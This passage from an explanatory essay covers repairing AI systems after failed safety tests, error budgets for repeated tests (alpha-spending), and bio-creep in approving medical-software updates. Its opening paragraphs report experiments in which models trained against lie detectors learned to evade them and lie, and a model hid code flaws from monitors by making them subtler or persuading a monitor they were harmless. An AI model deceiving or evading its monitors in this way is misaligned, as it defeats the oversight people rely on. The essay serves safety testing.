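Training against a detector does not always teach evasion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which the research organisation FAR trained models against lie detectors that read their internal activity. Models trained with reinforcement learning against a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training kept them close to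 their honest starting point.

In another experiment covered by the overview, Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code from automated monitors. When the only monitor read just the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the only monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the flaw was harmless. When Anthropic used both monitors together, reasoning no longer helped the model get flaws past them.

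These results support repairs that use strong and varied detectors. But the researchers had set up the lies and flaws themselves, so they could check what the models had done. A developer repairing a real failure can't check this way and needs a reserved test instead.

The next attempt's chance of success also depends on the type of repair, how far the developer rolls the training back and how much the developer learned from the test about the cause. According to the overview, a plain penalty is likely to teach misbehaviour that is hard to detect, and there are many alternatives. A developer can fix the training task that made cheating possible, or leave out of training the runs in which the model cheated. A developer can also describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from that description and train the model to follow it.

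Finding the cause of a failure is itself a research problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. A developer who knew which pressure had produced the fault could fix it by removing that pressure, without training against the test.

### An error budget for all attempts

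Since extra attempts give bad designs extra chances to pass, the developer should limit the risk of a false pass for the whole project, not just for each test. The simplest way is to divide the allowed risk equally among the attempts. With a total risk of 5% and at most five attempts, each test may have a 1% risk of a false pass. In the earlier test of 5,000 trials against a 5% harm limit, a design could then cause at most 214 harms and still pass, instead of 224. A design with a true harm rate of 4.2% would pass 63% of the time instead of 85%.

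A developer who doesn't know how many attempts the project will need can give each one a shrinking share. One rule gives attempt k an error allowance of

α / (k(k + 1)).

For a total of 5%, the shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5%. Statisticians call this kind of schedule alpha-spending. They developed it for clinical trials, where researchers analyze one trial's accumulating results several times and each analysis uses part of the allowance. The same arithmetic works for a series of designs. The table lists how many harm-free trials each attempt would need to show a harm rate below 1%.

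| Attempt | 5% error every time | Five equal shares | Shrinking shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 459 | 368 |
| 2 | 299 | 459 | 477 |
| 5 | 299 | 459 | 637 |
| 10 | 299 | No attempts left | 766 |
| 20 | 299 | No attempts left | 900 |

Later attempts in a long series need moderately more trials, because the number of trials grows only logarithmically as the allowance shrinks. The hundredth attempt would need 1,216 harm-free trials, about four times the 299 needed for a single test without a budget. Good designs are more likely to fail the longer test, though. A design that does harm once in a thousand trials has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without harm but only a 30% chance of completing 1,216.

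The budget remains valid even if the developer learns from every failure, provided each attempt uses fresh trials. Whatever happened in earlier attempts, an unacceptable design passes the next one with a probability no higher than that attempt's share of the budget. The chance of a false pass anywhere in the series is therefore at most the sum of the shares. If the developer reuses old test items, this argument fails, and the much stricter rules for adaptive reuse apply.

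An error budget does not determine how likely a passing design is to be good. If none of a company's ideas work, at most one project in twenty will end in a pass, but every pass will be false. The budget also has to include unreported attempts and those by other teams in the same company, so the search log should record final tests as well as candidates.

### Small declines that add up

Repairs and updates continue after a design passes. Each new version needs approval, and a company will often compare it with the version it replaces. Regulators of medical devices face the same problem with diagnostic software. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration approved only fixed algorithms and reviewed each update separately, but it had proposed letting manufacturers update approved software under a procedure agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied what such a procedure should require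 in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019).

Under one approach, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a small margin worse on any other. Requiring improvement on every measure would block many useful updates. But the margin lets quality decline in small steps over successive updates, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep.

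In one simulation, the software detects a disease, and the two measures are the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. The margin is 5 percentage points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that gets worse alternates. Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. If both started at 90%, twenty updates would bring them down to 77.5%.

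Feng and colleagues found that comparing each update with the last approved version regularly led to this decline. Comparing every update with the original version lets a manufacturer lose any improvements made since then, and this policy did worst in a simulation where updates improved for 15 periods and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance in that simulation, so this dangerous policy can look good if most updates are improvements.

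Feng and colleagues' policies compare each update with every version approved so far. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. Because the update must pass them all, each comparison can use the full error allowance for that update. Feng and colleagues use only data collected after the manufacturer proposed the update, so the evidence is fresh.

A series of updates with no planned end also needs an error allowance that can be renewed. If every proposal permanently used up part of a fixed allowance, the manufacturer would eventually have almost none left for testing good updates, a problem known as alpha-death. One policy therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window and restores each test's share of the allowance once that test leaves the window. In simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 periods,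 which permits an error rate of a little over 1% per proposal if there is one proposal per period. This guarantee is weaker than a limit for the whole project, because ten consecutive windows could contain a total of two bad approvals on average.

The other policy gives the manufacturer a larger allowance whenever a version proves superior to the previous benchmark. It limits the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks. A ratio of bad approvals to all approvals would be easy to manipulate, since a manufacturer could add approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other. Both policies controlled bio-creep in the simulations without greatly reducing approval of useful updates.

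An AI developer faces the same risk with harm rates. If each update is allowed to be up to half a percentage point worse than the version before it, the harm rate can rise from 3% to 5% in four updates. A fixed 5% limit would stop the rise there, but users would already have lost the whole safety margin. The developer should therefore test each update against both the limit and the best version approved so far.

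The error guarantees of Feng and colleagues depend on the patients and the data source staying the same. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using their policies, because an update that looks worse this month may be better next month if the patients change. Users of AI systems also change what they ask for, which is another reason to run the old and new versions on the same recent tasks.
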